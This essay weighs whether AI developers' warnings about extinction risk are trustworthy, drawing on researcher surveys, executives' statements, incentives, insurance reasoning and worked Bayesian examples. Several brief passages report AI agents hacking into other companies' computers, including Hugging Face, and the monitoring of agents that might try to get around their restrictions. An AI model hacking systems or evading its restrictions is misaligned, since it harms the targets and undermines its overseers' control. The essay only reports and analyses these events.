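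People also risk little by predicting doom, because nobody can show that they were wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes this objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. When Elon Musk says that SpaceX will put people on Mars in five to seven years, a reporter can ask whether the company has a vehicle that could get there. But if Evan Hubinger says there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and everyone is still alive in 2036, he can say that he always thought survival was nine times as likely.

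Khlaaf is right that the number itself can't be tested, but people can test some of the steps behind it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right or the process fails. Biologists can investigate how hard those steps are without waiting for a catastrophe. Khlaaf's objection also applies to executives who say there is nothing to worry about, since decades of survival wouldn't prove them right either.

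### Who joins and who leaves

Estimates can be biased even if everyone is sincere. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among people who share that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will reasonably think it could do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction.

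Audiences do select themselves in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a public event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer for the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The Harvard question was about AI development that continued "unimpeded", and it came more than two years later, so self-selection probably explains only part of the gap.

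But selection doesn't show that the people selected are wrong. Seismologists probably worry about earthquakes more than most people do, partly because they know more about them.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because some of the people who worry most refuse to build AI or stop building it. Suppose 100 graduates could join AI companies, and half put the risk at 20% and half at 2%, for an average of 11%. If half of the worried ones refuse, the average among those who join is 8%. If instead all the worried ones join to work on safety, and half of the others choose different careers, the average is 14%. Both things happen, so we can't tell from selection alone whether a developer's staff are more worried than other people who know as much.

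### Why a developer might understate the risk

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. This is some evidence against the view that companies spread fear to sell products.

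Warning too loudly can also hurt a developer. If one of its systems later injures people, their lawyers will want to show the jury every time an executive called the technology deadly. Some customers and job applicants will go elsewhere, and politicians may be hostile. When Dario Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September 2026, President Trump called the fears "a hoax", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

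If companies issued warnings mainly to impress investors, the warnings should be strongest in the documents that investors read, but Anthropic's prospectus was milder than its staff's public statements. Someone who thinks the warnings are advertising could answer that lawyers write prospectuses and that investors also read the news. However, according to the Los Angeles Times, Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were downplaying how powerful their systems might become, which they would have little reason to do if they were using danger to advertise that power.

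People who build AI also have a motive to believe it is fairly safe, since otherwise they might have to stop. This doesn't necessarily lower their risk estimates. A researcher who puts the risk at 25% can keep a clear conscience by believing that it would be 30% without her. Her interest then distorts her estimate of how much she reduces the risk, rather than her estimate of the risk itself. Outsiders should probably be more suspicious when developers say they make AI safer than when they say it might kill everyone, because only the first claim helps them justify continuing their work.

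### Which executives warn

Most leaders of the biggest technology companies have dismissed the risk of human extinction from AI or avoided the subject, though they would be expected to talk about it if doing so helped sell AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in a *New Yorker* profile the same year. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and in 2016 Zuckerberg had called fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation without answering the question. By late 2024, however, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, as had Musk.

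There were exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Google's Sundar Pichai told *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it.

This pattern is evidence against an industry-wide campaign, but weaker evidence against a narrower suspicion about start-ups, which need to attract money and talent that Microsoft already has. A more innocent explanation is that some of these companies were founded by people who had long worried about superintelligence. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

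Companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence of whether they want regulation. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to impose binding safety rules on developers of the most capable models, and the governor vetoed it. If those companies had been warning about AI to get such rules, they should have supported the bill. They may want only rules they have written themselves, but that claim requires evidence that they have pushed for such rules. Otherwise, both support for a bill and opposition to it would count as evidence that companies warn about AI to get regulation.

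Altman's warnings softened as his company grew. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts what he wrote in 2015 with his 2023 appearance before Congress, where he listed concerns including privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but not extinction. Later that year he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei became more optimistic too. In October 2024 he published a long essay about how well things might go, partly in response to his reputation as a doomer.

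The softening didn't last. Amodei's next long essay, in January 2026, covered five kinds of danger in roughly 22,000 words, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*. By September both men were calling for slower development, though their companies had grown enormously in the meantime, so growth can't fully explain what they say. They may have changed their tone because AI agents had begun breaking into other companies' computers, or because the public was alarmed and expected them to say something.

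### People with less at stake

Another way to check for bias is to look at the views of people who have left a developer. Geoffrey Hinton's own estimate, given after he left Google, was above 50%, higher than any figure the chief executives have given. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when, according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). LeCun dismissed the risk while at Meta and has continued to do so since leaving. If salaries were making people more afraid, we would expect them to become less afraid after leaving, and these three did not.

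People often leave because they are worried, so former staff aren't a fair sample. They also aren't always more worried than the people who stay. The same paper cites a report that Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Some people who worry about AI never had a stake in an AI company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, gave a 20% probability of catastrophe in 2023. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested about 15% the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the idea seemed foolish. They have no AI products to sell, though they do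 have a book and a long-held position to defend.

Picking names like these can support almost any conclusion. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others called it low or said that nobody knew enough to give a figure.

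### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has polled people who publish in leading AI journals and at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited.

Grace and colleagues gave different versions of some questions to random groups of respondents, because small changes in wording can affect the answers. For example, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that many answers were rough guesses. They also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but not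 in forecasting.

The answers about extinction varied less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every respondent who finished the survey was asked two of four precise questions about something like extinction. The median answer was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the other. But some respondents gave much higher answers, and on one question with a 5% median, the mean was 16.2%.

Critics point to non-response bias, since people who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about it. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against the bias, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

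We can work out how much difference the bias might make. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose researchers who hold this view were twice as likely to respond as those who don't. If x is their share of everyone invited, their share of respondents is

2x / (1 + x).

If this equals 38%, x is about 23%, and if it equals 51%, x is about 34%. So even with a strong bias, about a quarter to a third of the field would give a 10% chance or more.

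In September 2026 AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median risk estimate was around 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures from a December 2024 survey of researchers, apparently the same one. A quarter put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. Scher described the outcome more narrowly, as "kills us all". Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, but one of the 2023 questions also produced a median of 10%, so the apparent rise may depend on which wordings we compare.

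On these figures, about a quarter of researchers put the risk at or above Amodei's 25%. The headline results don't separate company researchers from academics, so we can't use them to measure how working for a developer affects an estimate.

The small study *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares the views of company and university researchers, using interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI improving itself would lead to explosive growth. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

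Company researchers might expect faster progress because their employers benefit when people believe in it, or because they see systems that outsiders don't. A year after the interviews, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. This is weak evidence that the insiders knew something outsiders didn't, because Claude models did the rating. Company leaders also expect faster progress than outside experts do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a survey that contrasts leaders who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 with a panel that expects it later. Experts outside the companies have tended to underestimate AI progress, so the leaders' incentive to be optimistic doesn't show that they are wrong about its speed.

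### Would insurers know better?

An insurer has a reason to estimate risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts and lists mandatory insurance among the ways to make companies bear costs that now fall on the public.

For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts thought there was more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion over five years is an expected loss of $10 billion, so an insurer who agreed with them would want at least $2 billion a year to cover it in full. If insurers competed to offer that cover for $20 million a year, they would evidently think the experts' estimates were about 100 times too high.

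A refusal to offer cover would be harder to interpret. An insurer may refuse because it thinks the risk is large, because it can't estimate the risk, or because thousands of customers might claim on the same day. Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe mainly concerns the third reason. Insurance prices can't reflect the risk of extinction, because no insurer would have to pay out afterwards and so none has a reason to charge for it.

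### What developers do

Anthropic has kept releasing models, although we might expect a company to stop if it believed it had a 25% chance of helping to cause a catastrophe. It released a new version of Sonnet two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, and a new version of Haiku on 7 October 2026. Its home page, *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier*, lists both among its latest releases.

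But people who believe the risk is high can still have reasons to build. Suppose a developer thinks that its rivals will build superintelligence whatever it does, with a 22% risk of catastrophe, and that by taking part it could spread better safety methods and reduce the risk to 20%. It should take part, even though it thinks the project has a 1 in 5 chance of ending in catastrophe. Dubach sets out Anthropic's version of this argument, which is that by staying at the frontier it can hire the best alignment researchers, gain credibility with governments and develop practices that its rivals copy.

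The argument depends on a difference of two percentage points that nobody can measure. If another competitor makes everyone hurry, the risk might rise from 22% to 24% instead. If five companies reason this way, each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, although all five would prefer to stop together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls this a collective action problem. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

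A developer who thinks the risk is 0.1% and wants to get rich will also build AI, so we can infer very little about what a company's leaders believe about the risk from their decision to build.

Pauses look more informative because they cost money. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a company with no fear of human extinction might have done the same, because it would still have had lawsuits and regulators to think about. A long pause that followed no scandal, while competitors kept training, would be much better evidence that a company's leaders were afraid.

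Spending might seem a better test. Anthropic disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI itself, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That looks small for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

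The 6% figure may understate Anthropic's safety effort. Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour uses almost no computing. The share of staff or money that goes to safety would be a fairer measure, and comparable figures from other developers would show whether 6% is unusual.

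### How much a statement should change your mind

A developer's motives can help us judge how much weight to give its word, but even knowing all of them wouldn't tell us how dangerous AI is. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* points out that a danger can be real whether or not talking about it is profitable.

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the risk is high, meaning that a well-informed and impartial person would put it at 10% or more. A developer then says publicly that the risk is at least 10%. If he would say this with probability 0.6 when the risk is high and 0.4 when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

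(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 7%.

You have learned little, because he was quite likely to say it anyway. If he had only a 0.1 probability of saying it when the risk isn't high, the answer would rise to 24%. The table adds two cases and shows what to think if he declines to give such a figure when asked.

| Chance he says 10% or more if the risk is high | Chance he says it if the risk isn't high | Your probability that the risk is high if he says it | If he doesn't |
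|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 34% | 3.7% |

When a developer does warn of danger, how informative the warning is depends only on the ratio of the first two columns. The cautious developer in the last row would usually keep quiet even if the danger were real, but he almost never gives a false alarm, so his warning is the most informative of the four.

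The 24% is the probability that the risk is high, not the probability of catastrophe. If a high risk is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a low risk is 0.5%, your overall probability of catastrophe starts at about 1.5%. It rises to 1.9% after the statement in the second row and to 5.2% after the one in the third.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. Five independent statements like the one in the second row would raise a 5% probability to about 29%. But if four of the speakers are repeating the fifth, or all five work in the same office and read the same essays, the probability stays much closer to the 7% that one statement would give.

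The hard part is choosing the second number, which depends partly on the long history of these warnings. Altman wrote about the threat to humanity before OpenAI existed, which is good evidence that he meant it, but it also means he can't have learned it from OpenAI's models. Someone who held a view in 2015 and repeats it in 2026 would probably have repeated it whatever the models were like, so his statement is only weak evidence about the systems he has seen.

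For the same reason, we learn more when someone changes his mind. If LeCun announced that he now put the risk at 10%, that would be stronger evidence than another warning from Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano's recent warning falls somewhere in between. He has worried about AI for years, but the near-term timing is new. In September 2026 he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

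We should treat reassurance the same way. Suppose a chip maker's chief executive would dismiss the danger with probability 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.95 if it weren't. When he dismisses it, your probability that the risk is high falls only from 5% to about 4.7%.

All of this applies to people who give only a number. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how we would react if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. We would ask for their evidence, and their sincerity wouldn't help much. Developers who give reasons let other people look for a faulty step, and those who publish data let them check the result. Motives matter much less once outsiders can do that, because a repeatable test gives the same answer whoever runs it.

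Companies can still choose which data to publish, so outsiders need access to the rest too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. In August 2026 the company screened more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. An evaluator could read a few hundred of the blocked decisions and judge whether the agents were making harmless mistakes or trying to get around their restrictions. She could not check Hubinger's 10% estimate in any comparable way.
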